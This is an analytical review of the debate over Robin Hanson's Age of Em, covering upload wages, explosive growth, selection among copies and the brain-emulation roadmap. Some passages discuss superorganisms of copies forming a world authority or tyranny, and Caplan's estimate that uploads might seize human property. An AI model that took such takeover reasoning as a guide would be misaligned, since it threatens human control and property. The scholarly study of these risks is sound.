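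Alexander worries about engineers editing emulations. They could try crude changes even with a poor understanding of the brain. For example, they could simulate a stimulant in only one region of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects, then test it on a thousand copies and restore any that it harmed. An employer might also control a worker's sense of reward directly. Alexander expects such changes to produce workers who think only about the task in front of them, and doubts that they would have much in common with us.

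Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that our existing habits of mind evolved because they were useful, so competition would tend to repurpose them before discarding them. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendships help people get things done at work. A reader's comment under the post describes the opposite pressure. If an edited upload did the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies could take over an industry, and whoever made the edit could collect a share of their wages, so many people would look for such edits.

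The reply to Caplan seems to me stronger than the reply to Alexander.

We can learn from today's productive people which ordinary minds do well at work, but not much about edited minds, which nobody has yet been able to make. Unlike earlier workers, uploads can be saved and copied. This makes them easy to experiment on, which shortens the time for which knowledge of ordinary people remains a good guide. In 1994 Hanson wrote that investors might combine the equivalent of drugs or torture with repeated runs from the same starting point, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary. His forecast is therefore most credible for the early upload era, before much editing has taken place.

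In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), the private investor Peter McCluskey finds Hanson's assumptions about whether human-level intelligence will stay hard to understand the most uncertain. If it doesn't, engineers could redesign uploads early, or build AI that makes them unnecessary as workers.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Nordmann mainly objects to how conditional forecasts affect their readers. Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but the argument also applies to emulation. A sentence begins with a mere possibility ("if we could conquer ageing") and ends with a demand for action now, by which point readers have forgotten the "if". They then give their limited ethical attention to an imagined future, leaving less for technologies that are already changing the present. Sandberg thinks Hanson's book is open to this criticism because it does so little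 to show that emulation is plausible.

Hanson treats the scenario's likelihood as a side issue and claims less expertise on it. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books, any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. His own estimate was much higher. In the book, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% whether or not they do. If the analysis were worthless whenever the assumptions failed, those figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that they hold.

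Another difficulty, Sandberg warns, is that each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. Ten independent predictions that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being right. Hanson accepts this and puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". He offers it as a guide to a large group of similar futures, so a reader can use one prediction without believing the others.

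A forecast that depends on an unlikely event can still be useful, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect, but proposals to act on it should take the low probability into account. Baum objects that Hanson's book suggests subsidising the relevant technologies to bring the transition sooner, and calls this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". Hanson replies that he tried not to take much of a position on whether a world of uploads would be good. But a subsidy makes sense only if the transition is both achievable and desirable, and describing what would happen afterwards does not establish either.

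In the Extropy essay, Hanson advises people who may live to see uploads not to rely entirely on their wages, and to put savings into assets such as shares in funds or real estate. He adds in a footnote that they should do the same in case AI arrives first.

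## What would copying do to wages, population and growth?

Hanson advises against relying on wages because he argues that copying could drive them down. For several centuries, wealth has grown faster than population. But uploads willing to copy themselves, he argues, could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them. Their population would then grow faster than their total wealth, and wages would fall for both uploads and humans.

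### From one willing upload to a cheap trade

The essay in Extropy uses the contract lawyer as its example. Suppose she doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if the copy would find its life worth living, which means that its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can instead borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lawyer may also like the company of copies and dislike the competition, but there is still some expected income above which she will make another one.

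Many uploads would refuse to copy themselves, but those who accept this reasoning will keep copying until the wage falls to the lowest they will accept, unless someone stops them. A few such uploads are enough to lower a trade's wage to that level, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up.

Suppose, as an invented example, that clients spend $12 billion a year on contract law whatever the hourly price, so halving the price doubles the hours they buy. At the start, 100,000 human lawyers each work 2,000 hours a year at $60 an hour. Then one good lawyer uploads. Each copy of her costs $3 an hour in electricity, cooling and space, and pays another $3 an hour on the loan that bought its hardware. She won't make a copy unless it also has $4 an hour to spend on itself, so the lowest rate she will accept for its work is $10 an hour. Later a second lawyer uploads who would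 be content with $1 an hour for comforts, which lowers the minimum to $7.

| | Before uploads | First upload copies herself | Second upload undercuts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $60 | $10 | $7 |
| Hours bought per year | 200 million | 1.2 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Lawyers at work | 100,000 humans | 600,000 copies | 857,000 copies |

Humans who can't live on $10 an hour leave the trade, even though it now employs six times as many lawyers. Twenty rounds of doubling would be more than enough to produce all the copies from one original. If clients wanted little extra legal work at the lower price, there would be fewer copies, but the wage would still fall to $10 because it depends on what the copies will accept.

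Hanson expects wages to fall more slowly and less far than this, because early uploads would have poor bodies and need training on the job. If no upload knew a trade, one would have to borrow money to learn it. Its family of copies might then limit their numbers to keep the wage high enough to recover the cost, much as software companies charge more than the cost of one more download. A large family of copies would also think alike, which is a handicap in creative work. Hanson suspects that copies would try hard to differ from one another, citing evidence that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart. Sameness might help in contract law, since every copy would share one reputation.

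None of these obstacles looks permanent if several people with different talents upload. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that about a thousand scanned people competing for jobs, plus a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, would bring almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The uploads would be poor in that they would spend most of their income on staying alive, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime.

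### When factories can make workers

The same change would affect how fast an economy can grow. Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output depends on capital. If a is one third, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. The next doubling adds another 26% but costs twice as much, so investment alone eventually stops paying. For this reason, a commentary from the Niskanen Center calls the scarcity of people the fundamental speed limit on growth.

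Uploads would turn L into something factories build. Doubling K and L together doubles output, which is enough to pay for the next doubling. Suppose uploads do nearly all the work, and owners divide their investment between machines and upload hardware in the most productive proportion. The equation then reduces to

Y = B × Z

where Z is the combined value of the machines and the upload hardware, and B is what each dollar of that stock produces in a year after running costs. If owners reinvest a share s of output and nothing wears out, the stock grows at the rate s × B, even if technology stands still.

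Growth now depends on how fast the economy can reproduce its own equipment. If owners reinvest half of output and the equipment takes a year to produce its own value (B = 1), the economy doubles about every 17 months. If the equipment takes only two and a half weeks (B = 20), the doubling time falls to under four weeks.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results are fragile, because growth continues at a steady rate only if doubling every input exactly doubles output. If output slightly less than doubles, growth from accumulation alone eventually dies away. If it slightly more than doubles, output accelerates toward infinity. The first case seems likely, because nobody can manufacture land or ore deposits.

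Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, drafted in 1998, had avoided this problem by assuming diminishing returns from the start. Output in his basic model depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. Doubling all three raises output by only about 70%. Labour is the sum of humans and any machines able to replace them, including uploads. While those machines cost too much for anyone to buy, the steady growth rate is

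g = (gA + 0.25 gH + 0.02 gC) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

where gA is the rate at which general technology improves, gH is human population growth and gC is the rate at which computer prices fall. Once the machines are worth buying, labour's exponent moves over to computers:

g = (gA + 0.27 gC) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

Hanson assumes that technology improves 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes gC about 35%. Output then grows 4.3% a year under the first equation, doubling every 16 years, and 45% a year under the second, doubling every 18 months.

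The model therefore avoids the knife edge, but only if hardware keeps getting cheaper. With constant computer prices, the second equation gives growth of only about 4.3%, no more than Hanson's figure for the economy without intelligent machines.

It also describes two phases for wages. At first, wages rise because computers make people more productive. Once machines can replace people, wages fall as fast as computer prices do, possibly below what a human needs to live. An exception would be work that customers insist on having a human do. If such jobs kept human labour's exponent at 0.05, human wages would keep rising with output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

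Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review later models and find the same broad pattern, in which machines that can replicate themselves dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Hanson, by contrast, expects in his book that wages will make up a larger share of income. This disagreement may be partly about how income is classified. An upload spends most of its wage on hardware, so the same dollar can count as a worker's pay or as a return on a machine.

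### Farming, industry and the next doubling time

Hanson's best-known growth figure is far more extreme than 18 months and comes from a different method. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, history consists of three eras of steady growth, with the earlier growth of animal brains as a rough precedent.

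| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

World output doubles about every 15 years. The fitted figure is shorter because the model treats the shift from farming to industry as unfinished. If growth sped up in the next era by one of the factors in the table, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

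That narrow range depends on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four growth terms, which describes the past almost as well but gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. When he tested both curves on data ending in 1900, the sum predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred curve predicted 22-fold.

The data for the distant past are also thin. In an article for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman notes that they come mainly from one economic historian, Brad De Long. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky points out that the record could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate eras, in which case there may be no typical jump to extrapolate.

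*The Age of Em* adds an engineering argument. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson combines this with the historical pattern and settles on a doubling time of one month. At that rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim" in his review for Econlib. He argues that zoning rules alone could slow such growth, as could shortages of resources or any essential task that uploads did badly and humans had to do at their own pace. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He says obstacles might delay the new era, but a city or nation that overcame them could quickly dominate the world. In his rejoinder for Econlib (2016), Caplan says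 that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and puts its chance at one in a million even if uploads exist. In another Econlib post (2016), he concludes that the world economy will never double even in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks in a comment on that post which piece of infrastructure no technology could ever double in a year. Caplan's post names only general kinds of bottleneck.

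Caplan has the stronger case on whether the economy could double in a month. A printer that makes half its own parts is far from an economy that makes all of its own, and Hanson's formal model gives a doubling time of about eighteen months, although he considers its assumptions conservative. But Caplan's confidence that the economy could never double even in a year seems hard to justify, because the limit on growth he is used to comes largely from scarce human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to tenfold faster growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They find such growth plausible but think high confidence is unwarranted.

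### Who would buy all this output?

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's posts, asks why anyone would want so many uploads. He argues that humans have a drive to have children, but nobody builds a computer just to have somewhere to run free software. Hanson answers that uploads would live near subsistence, and that economies at that level mostly produce what their members need to survive. For uploads, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications.

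This explains what the uploads would buy, but not why the owners of capital would keep paying for more of them. The growth model is built on the assumption that investors go on saving. If rich humans had all they wanted and spent their returns on leisure, growth would slow. Hanson's argument about evolution suggests it might not, because owners and uploads who reinvest would end up with most of the wealth, even if they began as a small minority.

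### Selection among copies

Natural selection changes human values too slowly to keep up with the modern world. Hanson notes in Extropy that the Hutterites, an American religious group, have averaged nine children per family for a century, but it would take many generations for groups like them to outnumber everyone else. Copying would remove this delay, because a copy starts with its original's values and an upload that copied itself freely could have a million descendants in less time than it takes to raise a child.

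As wages fell, more uploads would decline to make further copies. The population would come to consist of capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking from the start for such people, who would be the most likely to repay a loan.

Hanson expects selection to eventually favour uploads who spend on copies, training and leisure only as far as each raises their lineage's long-term wealth, rather than those who make as many copies as possible. Uploads who copied themselves for pleasure would multiply for a while and then run short of money, while those too reluctant to copy would own a shrinking share of the world. The successful uploads would rarely have children, who cost far more than adult copies. They would also take gambles in which most copies go broke and lose their hardware, because they would see losing a copy much as we might see forgetting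 a drunken party.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explores how competition of this kind could produce ever more sophisticated organisations while gradually eliminating what people care about. Hanson is less worried, and in his book he expects uploads to enjoy beautiful virtual surroundings and be proud of their work. Both outcomes are compatible with the economics, because selection preserves a pleasure only if it increases output enough to offset the resources it uses, or if it uses very few.

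### Superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper extends the argument about death to superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Members would let the group delete and replace them, as Alexander's imagined hospital does with its surgeon, and Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could try a new teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. It could also keep its best workers scarce, and therefore well paid, without a court having to stop them from copying themselves.

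Enough people might accept such terms to get this started. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that a person would survive having their body destroyed if a machine built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer leaned the other way. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even a selfish upload has a reason to encourage loyalty among her copies, because if she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want them to care about each other.

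Once wages were near running costs, a modest advantage in productivity would let such groups outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't. In Shulman's military example, a nuclear first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Individuals would recoil from that, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. Teams of inspectors from rival groups could also enforce a treaty together, and their employers could restore them to an earlier state afterwards so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman thinks superorganisms could unite into a single world authority, which might protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny.

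Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that organisms and firms have always achieved much more unity of purpose on small scales than on large ones. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge that knowledge. A group that keeps restoring one saved mind gives up most of this learning, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Property, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains from cooperation more easily. An upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware, which requires much less of it than devotion to a group does.

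Hanson and Shulman disagree less than their exchange suggests. In Hanson's book, short-lived copies do most of the work, and families of copies trust one another more than human families do. He also concedes that workers copied from one trained upload will find it easier to cooperate. They still disagree about scale, and Hanson's objection there is persuasive. Shulman shows why a team of copies might accept deletion, but gives less reason to expect billions of copies in different jobs to keep the same values. Shulman's argument is strongest where no court can enforce a contract, as in war or between states.

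### Bans, minimum wages and slavery

All of this assumes light regulation. The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and Hanson and Hughes (2007) debated what governments could do in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes would limit copying, cap working hours and require uploads to spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves. Hanson accepts that laws could raise wages, but says that laws that raised them a lot would do so by preventing most uploads from existing. He considers that a serious moral loss, because he thinks creating a life worth living is good. Hughes thinks people who don't yet exist have no rights.

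Hanson and Hughes also disagree about whether a minimum wage for uploads could be enforced. Hanson imagines an upload called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers, in a world where hardware costs $1 a year per upload and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, and none of them would complain. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer able to run an upload, in every country. Hanson doubts that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their free-market level. Hughes answers that people evade today's labour laws too, that automated surveillance will make enforcement cheaper, and that voters can decide how much surveillance to accept. Both agree that enforcement would require global governance. Hanson's tenfold limit is a guess, but his example explains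 why a minimum wage would be harder to enforce for uploads than for humans.

Uploads might also be paid nothing. Caplan expects owners to force them to work by threatening them with pain, and points to Soviet nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under fear of execution. Hanson replies that slaves have rarely been known for productivity, and that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour. He adds in his book that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning workers.

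The lawyer example only partly supports this last point. When the wage is $60 an hour and a copy costs $6 an hour to run, including its loan, an owner who pays it nothing keeps $54. At a wage of $10, the owner keeps only $4, but that is still 40% of the wage bill, and a fiercely competitive market would reward that saving. Giulio Prisco, a commentator on the debate, concludes that uploads will need both laws and technical protection against enslavement. Who collects the upload's pay makes little difference to human workers, though, because they face the same cheap competitor.

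### Who gains and who loses

In the example, clients gain about $21.5 billion a year when the price of a lawyer falls from $60 to $10 an hour, measured as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay for each hour and what they now pay. The human lawyers lose at most $12 billion, so the gains are large enough to compensate them and leave everyone better off. Hanson claims the same is true of the transition as a whole, with total wealth rising even though wages per worker fall.

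Whether a person gains depends on what they own. A lawyer with shares in many companies, including those that lend to uploads, might stop working and still grow richer. A lawyer with debts and no savings would lose $120,000 a year, though contracts would cost less. The copies would be poorer than their originals, but Hanson says they would have chosen that, much as parents choose the expense of children.

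Hanson suggests in Extropy that people should be able to trade part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. This would work only if they acted early, because nobody will pay much for a share of a lawyer's future earnings once uploads are clearly coming. He also worries that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into their house, and that those who fail to diversify will later demand help. If politicians must act, he would rather they tax uploads and copies than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out.

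Hughes doubts that owning shares would protect humans well and prefers a guaranteed basic income. Hanson asks who would pay for it. Uploads would be much poorer than humans if each copy is counted separately, so taxing them would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich. But some uploads would be very rich if each family of copies is counted as a unit. Hughes replies that money should go from rich to poor, whether they are humans or uploads. That doesn't settle how to count copies, but taxing human owners of capital and giving the money to humans who have none would avoid much of the difficulty.

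Caplan and Hanson did agree on one forecast, which Caplan records in *What the Future Holds*. Humans would keep living well above subsistence, while far more numerous intelligent machines earned only enough to keep running. Caplan doubts that uploads with human natures would tolerate this for long. Many generations of fast uploads would pass in one calendar year, and he calculates that if each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be about 40%. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation assumes about a hundred generations a year, each with an independent chance. Hanson expresses a "reasonable hope" that uploads would spare human owners because both would depend on the same laws and banks, but he offers no lower figure.

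In 1994 he compared the danger of an upload revolt to the danger of short people rising up to kill the tall. He argued that short people don't do this because they live and work with tall people and would have to wonder who might be next. He therefore recommended letting uploads live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else, and warned that very heavy taxes on them might provoke the revolt that humans fear. That risk limits how much money his plan for compensating the losers could safely raise.

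## What must be true of the brain for emulation to work?

Every forecast about upload wages and growth assumes that a computer can run a mind copied from a brain. This is possible only if brains have certain properties, and nobody has yet shown that they do. Sandberg and Bostrom list these properties as assumptions that experiments could test. Six of them concern whether an emulation would behave correctly. Another, that the same mental state can exist in different materials, matters only for whether the emulation would be conscious.

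### The roadmap's assumptions

Computability is the assumption that an ordinary computer, given enough time and memory, could calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour. The clearest evidence against it would be a person with a mental ability that no program could have, such as being able to tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this, and nobody has shown that a person can. Someone who answered correctly in every test would cast doubt on computability but could not disprove it, because a program can store any finite list of right answers.

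A computer can store a neuron's smoothly varying voltage in steps smaller than the brain's own noise, which addresses the common doubt about emulating an analogue brain digitally. A neuron's voltage swings by about 100 millivolts during a spike. A 16-bit number divides that range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each, while the background noise in recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts.

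Non-organicism is the roadmap's name for the assumption behind Hanson's porting analogy, that modellers must understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. The assumption would be wrong if a model built from complete data on the parts of a small nervous system failed until researchers added a theory of what the whole system was doing.

Component tractability means scientists can understand the parts well enough to model them. It would fail if some type of neuron, kept alive in a dish and measured in every available way, still responded in ways no model predicted.

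Simulation tractability means that a practical computer can run at least the coarsest adequate model of the whole brain. The computation required rises steeply with the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms in an ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane, cover at most a few microseconds. Important events in the channel often take milliseconds or longer.

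Brain-centredness is the assumption that a model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body in detail. It would be refuted if an accurate brain model worked only when attached to a fully detailed body. The spinal cord is worth including because it also learns. With a generic cord, an upload might need months of subjective time to relearn how to move. Including the person's own cord would add little work, since it has only 13.5 million neurons. The brain also responds to hormones, nutrients and other chemicals in the blood, perhaps 2,500 compounds, but the levels of most of these change over seconds or longer.

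*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), a philosophy paper otherwise sceptical of emulation, treats the body as a small obstacle at most, since anyone able to copy a brain could presumably also give it senses, limbs and some objects to handle. Caitlin Lienkaemper, who works at the McGovern Institute, a brain research institute at MIT, was one of six researchers interviewed for its *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* She objects that "I'm my body as much as I am my thoughts". That is a reason not to want to be uploaded, but it doesn't show that an upload would behave wrongly.

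### Scale separation

The remaining assumption, scale separation, determines which parts a model must contain. It holds when large-scale events depend on small-scale ones only through some summary, such as an average or a total. This usually requires the two kinds of event to differ greatly in size, speed or energy.

Sandberg and Bostrom's example is the laser. Its light comes from an enormous number of atoms exchanging energy with an oscillating field, and it forms patterns called modes that grow or fade. A textbook equation for the strength n of one mode is

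dn/dt = (g − k) × n − s × n²

Here g is the rate at which the atoms amplify the light, k is the rate at which light escapes, and s measures how quickly a bright mode uses up the atoms' stored energy. If g is larger than k, the mode grows until n reaches (g − k)/s. Otherwise, it dies out. The atoms enter the equation only through g, k and s, so we can use it without knowing what any particular atom is doing.

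Turbulence is an example of a system without scale separation. Large eddies in a fluid break up into smaller ones, which break up again, and there is no gap between the sizes where a modeller could safely stop. Small eddies also affect large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones for long without following the small ones. Engineers can still estimate averages, such as the drag on a wing. But emulating a particular person would require the equivalent of tracking individual eddies, because averages would not capture that person's memories.

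The condition can be written in the notation of the roadmap's definition of emulation. Let x be the full state of the brain, down to its atoms, and let f be the rule that gives the next state. A model keeps only a summary h(x), such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Leaving inputs aside, the model needs its own rule F such that

F(h(x)) ≈ h(f(x))

Updating the summary must give about the same result as updating the whole brain and then summarising it. Suppose that two synapses match in everything the summary records, but a few molecules are arranged differently, so one synapse is about to strengthen and the other to weaken. No rule F for updating the summary can predict both changes correctly, so modellers would have to add those molecules to the summary. If the same problem arose at every finer level, they would end up simulating every atom, which is hopeless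 for a whole brain. A coarser model might still act like a brain for a while, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

Nobody knows whether the brain has a suitable cut-off. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so models that average over groups of neurons will sometimes go wrong. That doesn't show that anything smaller than a neuron has such effects. More encouragingly, the brain replaces most of its proteins within weeks, while memories can last for decades. Memories therefore can't depend on particular molecules staying in place, though they could depend on patterns that the molecules maintain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model might replace a synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for its effects, or individual molecules with their concentrations.

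### Chaos and noise

Chaos seems to be a problem for any such summary. If small differences in brain activity doubled every 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the activity itself after 30 doublings, or 1.5 seconds, and no scan could be accurate enough to prevent that.

But if a living brain could go through the same second twice, its spikes would diverge just as quickly. Synapses sometimes fail to respond to a spike, and some events inside them involve so few molecules that chance decides the outcome. The person would still have the same character and memories both times. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a softer standard, under which a model's errors need only stay below the brain's noise. Climate models meet a similar standard, since they can describe Oxford's winters forty years from now without predicting whether it will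 rain on a given day.

Experimenters can measure how much a brain's responses vary across repeats of the same trial, and use that variation as the tolerance for a model's errors. Software can supply the noise from a random number generator. That would be inadequate only if the brain's apparent noise contained a hidden pattern that the brain uses, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of one.

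Errors smaller than the noise can still add up to a large error if they are all in the same direction. If noise randomly raises or lowers a synapse's strength by 1% a day, the strength will typically have drifted by about 32% after 1,000 days. If a model makes every synapse an extra 0.1% stronger each day, its synapses will be 2.7 times as strong as they should be after 1,000 days, even though the daily error is only a tenth of the noise. The noise standard is therefore much easier to meet for a few seconds of activity than for years of learning.

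### The eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels for the cut-off, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 adds to the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | The information each mental function handles, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
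| 3 | Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
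| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The coarse levels need little computing power but a great deal of theory. The designers of a level 1 model would have to know what every part of the brain computes, which is knowledge that emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. At level 10 the theory is mostly basic mechanics, but the model needs immense amounts of data and computing power. The hope is that an intermediate level is detailed enough to be accurate but still simple enough for people to understand and run.

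In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the level of detail needed for emulation between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought early emulations might need details from levels 8 and 9, but later ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out. For levels 4 to 6, the participants agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across.

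The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants besides its authors, including some philosophers and an economist, and people who attend a workshop on emulation probably find it more plausible than most scientists do. The participants also disagreed about what makes someone an individual. Fiala thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture this, while others said at least level 5. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on emulation, points out that the answer depends partly on the aim. A generic emulation might need less detail than an emulation of a particular individual.

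Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question of necessary detail "unresolved" and say that only experiments can settle it. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping, told the McGovern Institute that he sees no scientific consensus on what would be good enough. *Replication Ethics* (2017) also states that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is adequate.

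### Could the brain be a quantum computer?

None of the estimates in the poll reached level 11, but some scientists would put the cut-off there. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum effects play an important part in the mind. Hameroff locates them in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Quantum computing relies on superpositions, in which a system combines several possible states. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys them. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that superpositions in neurons would last at most 10^−13 seconds, which is about ten billion times too short to affect ordinary neural activity.

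Supporters of quantum theories reply that something in the cell might protect the superpositions. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry, and no sign that intelligence requires them. They also thought it odd that evolution would produce a large, energy-intensive brain if each cell already contained so much computing power.

If the supporters are right, emulation might still be possible on a quantum computer. Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimate that the computer might have to represent 10^16 microtubules, each storing at least one quantum bit. Scanning could be even harder, because the laws of physics rule out exactly copying an unknown quantum state.

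### Reading function from structure

If the majority at the workshop was right about levels 4 to 6, modellers would have to work out the strength of each synapse and the behaviour of each neuron mostly from dead tissue. The main reason to think the information survives is that people have recovered with their identity intact after near-drowning in icy water, even when the cold had temporarily stopped their brain activity. The structure of their brains must therefore have preserved their memories.

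A 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a landmark, suggests that a microscope can reveal the strength of a connection between neurons. Holler's team measured connection strengths in slices of mouse cortex and examined the synapses under an electron microscope. The size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength.

Other properties are harder to see. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond normally, and they look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. A scan would need a chemical label to tell them apart. A neuron's shape can also be an unreliable guide to how it fires. Some studies of one large type of cortical neuron found that its shape predicted its pattern of spikes, but others found no such link.

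Recordings from living neurons help identify a neuron's mixture of ion channels, but they aren't always enough, because different mixtures can produce the same activity. A model might match every recording with the wrong mixture and then fail under new conditions, such as a fever or a drug.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can record most of the neurons and then map the same brain. Researchers could then apply the result to mammals. The plan is sensible, but findings from worms may not carry over well, since most of a worm's neurons don't seem to spike.

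### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Scientists have had a wiring map of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still have no faithful emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, another researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, concludes that wiring alone doesn't contain enough information. Too little effort and too few recordings could also explain the failure, but a more direct test supports Deng. Randi and colleagues (2023, described in Zanichelli and colleagues) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses that can reach unconnected cells.

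Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Scientists knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would need some that were still undiscovered. They expected the extra modelling to be a minor problem because the new ones would work much like the known ones. But they said that measuring all the effects would be a sizeable challenge.

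Maps can also miss gap junctions, channels that link two neurons electrically without a chemical signal. The membranes there are 2 nanometres apart, so a scan with 5-nanometre resolution couldn't show the gap itself. Gap junctions seem fairly rare in mammals but occur in places such as the retina.

An emulation may also need to include glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Besides supporting neurons, glia pass signals among themselves and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If these signals matter in detail, a model would need at least ten times as much storage. The increase in computing would be smaller, because the signals change over seconds rather than milliseconds.

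Despite these omissions, models based on the fruit fly's connectome have predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist also interviewed by the McGovern Institute, finds such results promising. Fiete says the test will be to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

Mandelbaum objects more broadly that drugs and hormones change people's moods and drives without rewiring their brains, so psychology must depend on something below the level of the connectome. Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. Consciousness may require the brain's particular biology, in which case an upload might lack it. Or the mind may depend on functions carried out inside neurons, perhaps down to the level of their chemistry or lower. In that case, emulation would remain possible in principle, but people would have to learn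 and copy far more than its supporters had hoped.

In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson replies that this point is not new. He says every discussion of emulation he has seen in over thirty years considered how much detail inside neurons a model would need, and almost everyone expected the wiring to be insufficient. Levels 5 and 6 of the roadmap already include ion channels and chemical concentrations, which supports him. Testosterone, for instance, affects behaviour, but a model may only need to include its concentration in the blood. There are several levels of detail between the wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule, a requirement that Mandelbaum warns would make emulation unworkable.

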